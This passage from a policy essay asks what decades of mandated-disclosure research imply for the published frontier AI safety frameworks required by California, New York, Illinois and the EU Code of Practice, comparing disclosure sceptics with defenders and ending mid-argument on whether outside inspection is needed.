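# Mandated disclosure research and its lessons for published frontier AI safety frameworks

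## What developers must publish, and how publication is supposed to change their conduct

A frontier safety framework is a standing document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models, how it tests for them and what it will do if they appear. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

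These laws rely mainly on mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give information to others rather than to behave in a certain way. Governments have imposed this duty on companies that sell shares, websites that collect personal data, food manufacturers and polluters, and researchers have spent decades measuring whether it changes how they behave. The AI laws are too new to have a comparable record, so the older fields are the best available guide to what these laws might achieve.

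Applying disclosure research to safety frameworks takes some care, because disclosures differ in kind. A factory that reports how many tonnes of a chemical it emitted is disclosing a measured result, while a developer that publishes a framework is disclosing the policies and procedures it says it will follow. Developers also publish a system card with each major model, giving its test results and the reasons for releasing it, which is closer to disclosing results.

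### Which firms, which models, and what a framework contains

A frontier model usually means one of the most capable AI models of its day. Legislators needed a measurable definition, so the three state laws define it as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a firm that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warned that more efficient training could put capable and risky models below the threshold.

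The laws concern catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a framework handles one such risk. Version 2.2 sets a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic promises to strengthen its security and its safeguards against misuse to a stated standard once a model crosses the threshold. Its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included an uplift trial, which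 examines how much a model's help adds to what novices can do. These details come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Whether a model crosses the threshold depends largely on how "significantly" is interpreted, and Anthropic decides whether a trial's result qualifies.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

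METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve published policies. All twelve described deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions under which the developer would halt development.

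Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the bill would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with penalties tied to the cost of the computing power. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, dropped all of these provisions, leaving largely a duty to publish. An early draft of SB 53 included outside audits for some systems, but legislators removed them before passage, Singer and Phillips-Robins note.

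New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment made the act similar to California's and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the main difference from the other two states' laws.

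Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard. That standard may not last. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, a company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

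The table summarizes what matters for disclosure in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European fine from Article 101 of the AI Act.

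| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework; a report with each new model | As California, but the framework must go into detail | As California, plus a redacted audit report each year | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
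| What goes only to an authority | Periodic summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | As New York | Unredacted framework within five business days; model reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; whatever other law requires | As California | As California | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
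| What must accompany a revision | A justification, with the new text, within 30 days of a material change | As California | As California | A changelog giving how and why, a version number and a date |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers may publish the per-model information in a system card, and in practice outsiders rely on the system card and the framework. If a developer redacts either document, the state laws require it to describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for redacting allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

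California also requires developers to follow what they publish. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The statute lists ten topics, from thresholds to the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but leaves the standards and methods to the developer, so the state enforces rules that the developer wrote. Nothing in section 22757.12 stops a developer from weakening a commitment, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification on time. It does not have to list what it changed, which will make revisions harder for outsiders to follow. Signatories of the European Code, by contrast, must describe how the text has changed.

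In Europe, a signatory must send the AI Office its whole framework but has to publish only a summary, and sometimes not even that. In Illinois, oddly, the private auditor may read the unredacted documents, but the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

### From publication to conduct

Publishing a document does not by itself make a model safer. In the usual account of how it might help, the firm publishes, a reader finds the text, understands it and acts on it, the firm gains or loses as a result, and the firm then changes what it does. For example, a hospital group's procurement officer, choosing between two developers, might notice that only one commits to outside testing before release and give that one the contract. The losing developer's managers might then find out why they lost and make the same commitment.

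People other than customers can also respond to a published framework. An investor could sell shares, an insurer could raise a premium, an engineer could turn down a job, and a legislator could call a hearing. Few of them will read the framework themselves, so they depend on analysts, journalists, rating groups and watchdogs to summarize and interpret it. Managers who expect a bad reaction may also change course before they publish, in which case the duty to disclose has worked even though no outsider appears to have acted.

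But publication changes a developer's conduct only if every step in the chain happens. A buyer who understands the document but has no other supplier will change nothing. A lost contract will also change nothing if it is too small for anyone in charge of safety testing to hear about. Researchers use the term "real effect" only for the last step, a change in the firm's own conduct that the reporting duty caused. They don't count a fall in the share price or a better-informed public as a real effect, though either may lead to one.

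A publication duty can also change conduct in two ways that don't depend on outsiders' choices. The first is by making the developer write its practices down. A developer that must describe how it secures its model weights, or how it reviews safeguards before using a model widely inside the company, has to settle on an answer or at least notice that it lacks one. Someone becomes responsible for the text, and an engineer who later sees a colleague skip a test can cite it. Kodama and Chen note that California protects employees from retaliation if they report a breach of the company's published safety policy.

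The other way publication can change conduct is through the courts. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. The false-statement rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. On this promise theory of publication, a framework matters because someone can hold the firm to it, even if the public never reads it.

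### Why a good firm might disclose unprompted

Mandatory disclosure needs a justification, because economists have a well-known argument that good firms will disclose voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and the result is usually called unravelling.

In a simple example, three developers sell services that differ in safety. Buyers would pay $100 for the safest, $50 for the middle one and $30 for the least safe, but they cannot tell which developer sells which. If all three developers stay silent, buyers offer each the average, $60. The safest developer therefore proves its quality and charges $100. Buyers now know that a silent developer must be one of the other two, so they lower their offer to $40. The middle developer then gains by proving that its service is worth $50. Only the least safe developer remains silent, so buyers can identify it and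 offer $30. Buyers end up knowing how safe each service is without any law requiring disclosure, though a law against lying may perhaps be needed.

The reasoning is sound, but it leans on conditions that AI safety mostly fails to meet.

Buyers must be able to check what a firm tells them. A framework consists largely of promises about future conduct, and the least safe of the three developers can easily copy the safest one's wording. Once it does, buyers can't use the wording to tell the firms apart, and all three are back at $60. Test results are easier to verify in principle, but only with the developer's cooperation. Under the European Code's standard, as Kodama and Chen summarise it, evaluators may need versions of the model with minimal guardrails, internal documentation and at least twenty business days before release. An ordinary customer has none of this. Buyers must also know that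 the firm has something to reveal, but from outside they can't easily distinguish a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld a bad result.

Disclosure must also be cheap. Suppose that proof costs $30 per sale. The safest firm still discloses, since it keeps $70 instead of $60. The middling firm would keep only $20, less than the $30 it could charge if buyers took it for the worst of the three. So it stays silent, and both it and the least safe firm sell at $40, which is $10 more than buyers would pay the least safe firm if they knew how safe it was. An AI developer that publishes a detailed account of its tests risks revealing its methods to rivals and the weak points in its safeguards to attackers. The redaction clauses exist for this reason. The new laws also discourage precision, since a developer can be fined for breaking a promise and a precise promise is easier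 to break than a vague one.

Customers may also not care enough about safety. A company buying a coding assistant wants it to be reliable, but most victims of a pandemic or an attack on the power grid would never have bought anything from the developer. If buyers gave safety a tenth of the weight it had in the example, the gap between the best and the worst firm would shrink from $70 to $7, and no firm would spend $30 on proof to win at most $7. This looks like the most damaging failure, because better tests and cheaper reporting would not fix it.

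Before 2026, unravelling was only partial. Twelve companies published policies although no American statute required them to, which is more than the pessimistic version of the example would predict. It is hard to credit the market for this, though, because governments were pressing for commitments at Seoul and developers had reason to expect regulation. Three of the twelve policies had no capability thresholds. New York's legislators found, in the New York State Assembly's text, that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient" and that disclosure should therefore be mandatory and standardised.

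A disclosure mandate can prevent firms from staying silent, impose the same burden on their rivals and give readers a common list of topics to compare. A penalty for false statements helps with verification only where somebody can show that a statement is false. Requiring publication cannot make customers care about risks to strangers, so changing a developer's conduct depends largely on readers with other motives, the firm's own staff and the attorney general. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state an intent to create more transparency and add that collective safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", which suggests that legislators did not expect transparency to be enough.

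## The argument that mandated disclosure fails, and the argument that it works under certain conditions

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, doubt that mandated disclosure does much good in any field. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a Harvard research project on disclosure policies, think it can work well and that one can often predict when it will. Neither side was writing about AI, but both studied many fields, and their disagreement shows which facts matter for safety frameworks.

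### The case that disclosure fails

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that mandated disclosure fails. This was a draft of an article published in 2011, which they expanded into a book in 2014. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, then reviewed other researchers' studies of whether such mandates work.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to mandated disclosure, in which a lawmaker orders someone who knows a lot, such as a lender, a doctor or a police officer, to give standard information to someone who knows little and has a decision to make. It helps only if the lawmaker picks a real problem and asks for the right facts, the discloser complies in good faith, and the recipient reads the disclosure, understands it and decides better because of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this demands too much of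 all three, and that better drafting won't fix the problem.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most people would rather not make complicated decisions, and make them quickly when they must. In *TMI?*, a review of their book, Bubb (2015) cites some of its examples. In one study, half the patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment, and in another, employees typically spent less than an hour on their retirement portfolio. Richard Posner, a federal judge and prominent legal scholar, admitted signing the papers for a home loan without reading them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider consider it sensible to skip disclosures.

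People who do pay attention often misunderstand what they are told. American police must give suspects in custody the Miranda warning before questioning them. The warning is short, but only 38.5% of detainees in one study showed a good understanding of even its easiest versions. Among college students who said they knew their rights, almost all wrongly believed that they would lose their right to a lawyer if they confessed. Even people who understand a disclosure may not benefit much. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that food labels affect what shoppers buy, but people who cut down on red meat tend to get the fat from dairy products instead.

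Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying disclosures doesn't solve the problem, because a complicated choice stays complicated however it is described. The annual percentage rate reduces a loan to one number, but a borrower still has to weigh a longer loan with lower monthly payments against a shorter one that costs less in total. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, simplified it in 1980 because the disclosures were too hard to follow, and heard the same complaints again after the 2008 financial crisis. This history is weaker evidence than they suggest, though, because legislators also keep revising building codes, and people don't conclude from this that the codes don't work.

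Even a well-designed disclosure competes with others for its reader's attention. Ben-Shahar (2014), summarizing the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, distinguishes overload, where one disclosure holds more than its reader can use, from accumulation, where too many disclosures compete for the same reader. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned its mortgage form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests. But borrowers receive it in a stack of at least fifty forms, and the Bureau doesn't control the others. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture, because each lawmaker who adds a disclosure uses up a little of it without considering the effect on the others.

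Defenders of disclosure often answer that experts can read disclosures for everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that reliable intermediaries are a substitute for mandated disclosure and don't need it to do their work. A magazine that reviews toasters, for instance, can buy and test them.

Legislatures keep passing these laws, usually because somebody has suffered and legislators want to respond. Disclosure looks cheap because it costs the government almost nothing, and it looks effective because in hindsight it seems obvious which fact people lacked. Companies prefer it to stricter rules. The Senate passed Truth in Lending 92 to 0. Officials rarely check beforehand whether a disclosure will inform anyone. *How Effective are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?* (Fraas and Lutter, 2016) examined major federal regulations from 2008 to 2013 and found that agencies seldom relied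 on controlled studies of comprehension when they imposed disclosure requirements.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the worst harm of mandated disclosure is that it displaces better regulation, because a legislature that has passed a disclosure law can claim to have dealt with the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, they respond to the common question of what should replace it. They answer that something that doesn't work needs no replacement, and that lawmakers should instead ask which problems need a real regulatory response.

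### How other scholars replied

That essay opened a seven-essay series in The Regulatory Review, *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015). The critics mostly accept the evidence about loans and medical consent but dispute how far it generalizes or what it implies.

The fourth essay in The Regulatory Review calls the book's thesis an overreach. It cites company accounts, fuel-economy figures and greenhouse gas reporting, and argues that a firm required to report may start to examine itself. It also objects that some of the text the book mocks, such as Apple's very long iTunes terms, is legal self-protection that no government demanded. This objection seems right, and it removes some of the book's most vivid examples. The essay's appeal to passports and tax returns is weaker, because in those cases people give facts to an official who already has the power to act on them. Those cases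 do resemble the incident reports that AI developers must send to state authorities, which is a reason to judge those reports separately from the published framework.

In the sixth essay in The Regulatory Review, a critic agrees that disclosure fails consumers but blames the law behind it, calling disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book describes a car buyer who drove home before the dealer had settled the financing, only for the dealer to back out of the deal. The critic argues that a clearer form would not have saved her and that the law should have forbidden the practice. The critic shares Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry that disclosure crowds out better rules, but wants more regulation where they often trust the market.

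Bubb argues that disclosure can change behaviour without informing anyone. After Starbucks posted calorie counts, customers bought 6% fewer calories per transaction, although surveys found no significant improvement in what they knew about calories. The counts may simply have made people think about calories at the till. People don't read safety frameworks while making a quick purchase, so this mechanism is of little use to developers' critics. But the result does show that a disclosure's failure to inform readers doesn't prove it had no effect. Bubb wants researchers to test disclosures case by case and thinks a general presumption against them makes the same mistake as a presumption in their favour.

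Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguishes two aims of disclosure, each of which needs its own test of success. A static disclosure should help people choose among the products already on sale, while a dynamic one should lead sellers to offer better products. Much of the sceptics' evidence, such as comprehension scores, concerns static aims. A safety framework's aims are almost entirely dynamic, so a finding that the public cannot understand it would be weak evidence that it fails.

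### The case that disclosure works when people can use it

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international. Fung, Graham and Weil used published research to rate the effectiveness of eight of the American policies. They rated three highly effective: corporate financial reporting, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, and data on banks' mortgage lending. They rated nutrition labels, toxic pollution reports and workplace chemical warnings moderately effective. The two they rated ineffective were reports on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania hospitals and advance notices of plant closings.

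A policy counted as effective only if it changed behaviour in the intended direction. A shopper who reads a label and switches to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat has responded to the disclosure without advancing the goal of reducing heart disease.

Their explanation of the ratings starts with people's habits. In an earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), Fung, Weil and colleagues traced the chain already described, from publication through readers to the firm's managers. They call a disclosure "embedded" when it becomes part of how people routinely make decisions. A highly effective disclosure is embedded twice, because users factor the information into their decisions and managers factor users' reactions into theirs.

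For users, this is likely when the information helps them with a goal they already have, reaches them in a form and at a time and place that fit how they decide, and makes sense to them. The same conditions apply to managers. Users' reactions must affect something the firm cares about, fit the way its managers take in information, and make sense to those managers.

Los Angeles restaurant grades meet all of these conditions. Diners see an A, B or C in the window as they choose where to eat, and owners can see when customers stay away. Plant-closing notices fail on timing. Employers must give sixty days' warning, but they decide to close the plant long before that, so workers learn of the decision too late to change it.

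The ratings match the theory closely, though the same researchers judged both how embedded each disclosure was and how well it worked. They also chose mature policies with strong mandates and plenty of existing research, so we can't use their three successes in eight to estimate how often disclosure laws succeed in general.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Ben-Shahar and Schneider lead with loans, medical consent and contracts, while Fung and colleagues lead with company accounts, restaurants and bank data. They reach similar judgments on the cases they share. Both treat nutrition labels as a partial success and hospital report cards as a failure.

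Mortgages show the difference best because banks make two kinds of disclosure about them. Borrowers receive the terms of their own loans in a stack of fifty forms, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider count among the clearest failures. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, banks must also publish whom they lend to, by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Hardly any borrowers look at these data, but Fung and colleagues describe how community groups and regulators used them to expose racial discrimination and press banks to lend more fairly. Banks are most attentive when they want to merge, because regulators then consider whether the banks have met their communities' credit needs.

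Of the eight, this is the closest precedent for safety frameworks. The public ignores the disclosure, but specialists read it and can still change what the firm does. The comparison is too favourable to frameworks in two respects. Banks disclose loans they have made, while developers disclose procedures they intend to follow. Critics of a bank also have leverage during merger review, when the bank needs a regulator's approval. The favourable studies mostly cover the 1990s and do not examine how the system fared in the 2008 crisis.

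### Which of the sceptics' premises apply to safety frameworks

Ben-Shahar and Schneider typically have in mind one person facing an unfamiliar choice, such as whether to sign a loan or have an operation. The main readers of a safety framework are not making that kind of choice. The sceptics do make a broader claim. Ben-Shahar's list of mandates includes the Securities Act of 1933, which requires companies selling shares to disclose their finances, and he says without qualification that disclosure does not work. But their evidence mostly concerns consumers, patients and suspects, and it can't by itself support a conclusion about professional readers.

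The premises about readers are much weaker for frontier AI safety frameworks. Amateurs dislike making decisions, struggle with numbers and lose patience with long documents, whereas METR's staff compare safety policies as part of their job. Specialists can use a complicated document, so it matters less that simplification fails. The accumulation of disclosures is also a smaller problem while there are about a dozen frameworks to follow, although every new system card takes more of the same few people's time.

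The claim that intermediaries don't need the mandate looks mostly wrong for AI. A reviewer can buy and test a consumer product, and anyone can query a public model, but outsiders have to rely on a developer to tell them how it secures its model weights and how it decides whether a test result should delay a release. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly answer that developers published policies before any state required them to. But some developers left out thresholds, so watchdogs couldn't compare them.

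The argument that mandated disclosure fails relies on premises about firms and lawmakers that hold almost entirely for frontier AI. A developer has good reasons to disclose as little as the law allows. Lawmakers also struggle to specify what firms should disclose, and California's lawmakers left the standards to developers.

Disclosure does not seem to have displaced a stricter rule in California. Governor Newsom had already vetoed the far more demanding SB 1047 when SB 53 took its place. Legislators have also continued to pursue stricter rules. Illinois added yearly audits within ten months of SB 53's signing, and Senate negotiators have since discussed letting the federal government block unsafe models. So far disclosure looks more like a first step than a substitute for stricter rules, though two years is a short time to judge.

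### The checklist, applied to frameworks

Fung and colleagues list six features that make a problem suitable for disclosure. The same researchers give a shorter version in the Transparency Policy Project's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For each condition, the table gives a case in which it causes trouble and an assessment of safety frameworks.

| Condition | Where it causes trouble | Safety frameworks |
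|---|---|---|
| Missing information adds to the risk, and disclosure can supply it | Earthquakes: nobody can yet say when and where one will strike | Partly met. Outsiders don't know what developers do, but developers are themselves unsure how dangerous a model is |
| People agree on how to measure improvement | Schools: parents and officials disagree about test scores | Not met. Developers choose their own thresholds and tests |
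| Firms can explain the risk in practice | Workplace chemicals: the exposure data are too complex | Met for specialists, less so for anyone else |
| Readers have the will and the means to act | Natural disasters: residents find it hard to move away | Partly met. Watchdogs want to act but have little direct leverage |
| Firms are able to reduce the risk | Processed food: some harmful fats have no good substitute | Largely met. Developers can test more, tighten security or delay a release |
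| It is acceptable for some people to end up safer than others | Leaded petrol: Congress banned it rather than labelling it | Not met. One careless developer could harm people everywhere |

The petrol example counts against relying on publication alone. If Congress had only required labels and let drivers choose, some communities would have gone on breathing more lead than others, and lead can damage children's brains. Catastrophic risk from AI has the same structure. If nine developers improve their safeguards because critics read their frameworks and the tenth does not, the tenth can still cause the disaster. For problems like this, Fung and colleagues recommend a standard that binds everyone, which disclosure can supplement.

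The lack of agreed measures is another reason to doubt that frameworks can be the main safeguard. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises policymakers to look for other tools when no consensus metrics exist or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to oversee the system. This advice comes from defenders of disclosure, so one can share the doubt without accepting the sceptics' argument. Publication might eventually help to produce common measures if watchdogs compare thresholds and developers converge on the better ones. Common measures would then be a benefit of disclosure, although the checklist treats them as a precondition.

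The conditions for embedding give a more mixed result. Frameworks have little value for ordinary customers but are quite useful to watchdogs, journalists and legislators, much as lending data matter to community groups and hardly at all to borrowers. Specialists can understand the frameworks, although the lack of a common format makes them slow to compare. A system card has the same timing problem as the plant-closing notice, because it is published with the model, after the developer has decided to release it. A framework has better timing, because critics can object to a threshold before any model reaches it.

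The weak point on the developer's side is that readers' reactions may not affect anything managers care about. Regulators ask how a bank has behaved before approving a merger, but developers have no regular equivalent. A large government contract might serve if the agency asked about the developer's behavior. Criticism of a framework is at least easier to interpret than poor cereal sales, which a food company may not be able to explain, because a watchdog can say exactly which commitment it finds too weak. Managers also don't always wait for criticism. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies cut their toxic emissions before the public and press had responded to the figures.

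Fung and colleagues add ten principles for designing the law. Four concern the people who use the information, and the American AI laws do badly on these. The laws don't require frameworks to be easy for ordinary citizens to use or quick to understand, and they don't set accurate and comparable measures or give watchdogs a standing role.

Two more principles are that a good law helps managers notice how readers respond and benefits at least some firms. California does not require a chief executive to sign the framework, though that might help. When a law made executives sign their companies' pollution reports, some said they focused on total emissions for the first time. The laws do benefit developers somewhat, because their rivals bear the same burden and the state laws are similar enough to spare everyone a patchwork of rules.

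The remaining four principles are feedback and revision, sanctions, enforcement, and links to other regulation. New York has already revised its act, but the revision reduced the fines. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to face it. Only Illinois backs its law with an audit. The state laws do not tie the framework to any licence or approval that a developer needs, so they lack the kind of link that made the mortgage data powerful.

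### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of this dispute is about temperament, but a good part of it is about things researchers can measure, such as who reads the disclosures. Fung and colleagues can accept a tiny readership if it includes the right people, as with the lending data. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would ask whether those people learned anything from the mandated text that they could not have found elsewhere. For frameworks, who the readers are and what they do next therefore matter more than how many there are.

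The two sides also disagree about how firms will respond. Fung and colleagues expect firms to change their conduct wherever readers' reactions affect the firms' interests, while the sceptics expect them to comply only on paper. The studies behind the most favourable ratings mostly concern firms that report results, such as profits, loans or hygiene scores. A duty to publish a plan could have a different effect, so it needs to be studied separately.

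If developers respond to the threat of fines by writing promises that no conduct could break, even expert readers will find nothing useful in the text. Sceptics expect this kind of resistance from firms. Fung and colleagues, who defend disclosure, found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve, and that the ones that grew stronger had the support of organised groups of users.

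Finally, disclosure may overload its readers. The sceptics' evidence for this comes largely from people who spent a few minutes on a document. Professional readers can spend days on one, but there are few of them, and they must also follow every revision and every new model's system card. Whether they can keep up depends on how fast the number of documents grows relative to the number of professional readers.

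## Is publishing a framework enough, or must outsiders inspect?

People in the debate over the new AI laws disagree about what publishing a framework achieves by itself, though hardly anyone thinks developers should keep their frameworks secret. Supporters of California's approach think a published promise that the state can enforce is a real safeguard. Critics think such a promise achieves little unless someone independent inspects the company, and some worry that binding developers to their promises will lead them to promise less.

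### How a published policy becomes binding

Under American privacy law, a privacy policy that almost nobody reads can still bind the company that wrote it. In 1998 only about 2% of websites had a privacy notice, but by 2001 nearly all of the most popular commercial sites had one. Solove and Hartzog explain in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that companies wrote these policies largely voluntarily, partly to persuade legislators that the industry could regulate itself. AI developers published their first frameworks in similar circumstances.

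Customers have had trouble enforcing privacy policies as contracts, although at first it seemed that they would do so. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government, and passengers sued the airlines for breaking their privacy policies. The suits failed, mainly because the passengers could not show that they had lost anything. One court also noted that they had not claimed to have read the policy. A customer who tried to enforce a safety framework as a contract would probably have the same trouble, since the customer loses nothing from a skipped test unless disaster follows.

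The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, relied instead on Congress's long-standing ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It argued that a company that broke its own privacy policy had deceived the public. The FTC didn't need to find a customer who had lost money, but it did have to show that the broken promise was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do. That is hard to show if few consumers have read the promise. But nearly every company settled, so courts rarely examined whether the promises were material.

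The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages and had misled them about why it collected their details. GeoCities agreed to post a clear notice of what it collected and to get parents' consent before collecting information from young children. Later settlements required some companies to delete data, set up privacy programmes or accept assessments by independent professionals. Breaking a settlement could cost a company far more than breaking the original promise. Facebook, which had settled with the FTC in 2012, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

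The FTC did this with a privacy division of only about 45 people, and it filed just over 170 privacy complaints between 1997 and early 2014, about ten a year. Solove and Hartzog nonetheless consider it the most influential force in American information privacy, because companies' lawyers study each settlement to work out what to advise. This is good evidence that companies paid attention to the FTC, but weaker evidence that they handled data better, which Solove and Hartzog did not try to measure.

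Under this method, the FTC had nothing to enforce against a company that promised nothing, except in a few regulated industries. SB 53 closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under the penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer's failure to follow its own framework is itself a violation, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. The state can also seek a fine for the first violation, which the FTC generally could not.

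SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to its ban on false statements, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework therefore seems to have a defence for making false statements, but not for failing to follow the framework.

California is more lenient than the FTC about revisions. The FTC came to treat some retroactive changes to privacy policies as unfair, but a developer in California can replace a promise it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new text with a justification.

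Anthropic argued for a law much like this in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), nearly three months before SB 53 became law. It thought rigid government standards would do harm, because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. A law could instead require each large developer to publish a framework and certify that it was following the framework, and could penalize false certifications. Existing whistleblower protections would then apply to employees who exposed such lies, because they would be reporting a violation of law. A legal duty would also stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

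Anthropic already published such a policy, so the proposal would have required little change from it while binding its rivals. That doesn't make the argument wrong. But apart from whistleblowers, the proposal's only check on compliance was the developer's own certificate.

Disclosure might also help legislators write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce both risks by making developers, who have much of the expertise, reveal their practices and the evidence behind them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the same strategy of starting with transparency and regulating further once there is evidence.

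The history of privacy policies is a warning against relying on publication alone. Companies published them partly to head off legislation, and Solove and Hartzog judge that this largely worked. Congress passed laws for a few industries but did not regulate most other uses of personal data. Evidence from AI developers is also a problem because they choose which tests to run and how to describe them. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs a stronger system for checking what developers say, and it does not regard SB 53 as the final step.

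### Why critics want inspection

A developer's promise is enforceable only if somebody finds out that the developer broke it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic means of checking compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, and will probably catch only egregious cases. Frameworks look harder to police than privacy policies, because customers may notice when a company sells their details, but a test that a developer skips may leave no trace outside the company.

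ARI also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for frameworks, so a developer could publish one that admits to doing essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. It adds that the law does not require a developer to reduce a serious risk it discovers in a model already on the market. This is slightly overstated, because a developer must provide any safeguards its framework promises, though the developer decides what to promise. ARI preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. New York later amended the act to resemble SB 53.

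Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes SB 53 for requiring developers to say what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails one. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the statute, so enforcement depends on one office with hundreds of other priorities.

A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, rates the law (SB 53) against ten principles of AI oversight. It finds partial alignment with three, vague alignment with five and no alignment with two. The ratings measure how far SB 53 is from a comprehensive safety law, which its drafters never claimed it was, but not whether it changes what developers do.

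*California's Disclosure Gambit* also points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. But government examiners, who had been inspecting the large banks for decades, didn't prevent it either. If one failure of this size were enough to discredit disclosure, it would also discredit inspection.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most careful version of the critics' case in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They studied laws that require developers to disclose what data they trained their models on, such as California's AB 2013, so their argument applies to safety frameworks only by analogy. They found three ways these laws fall short.

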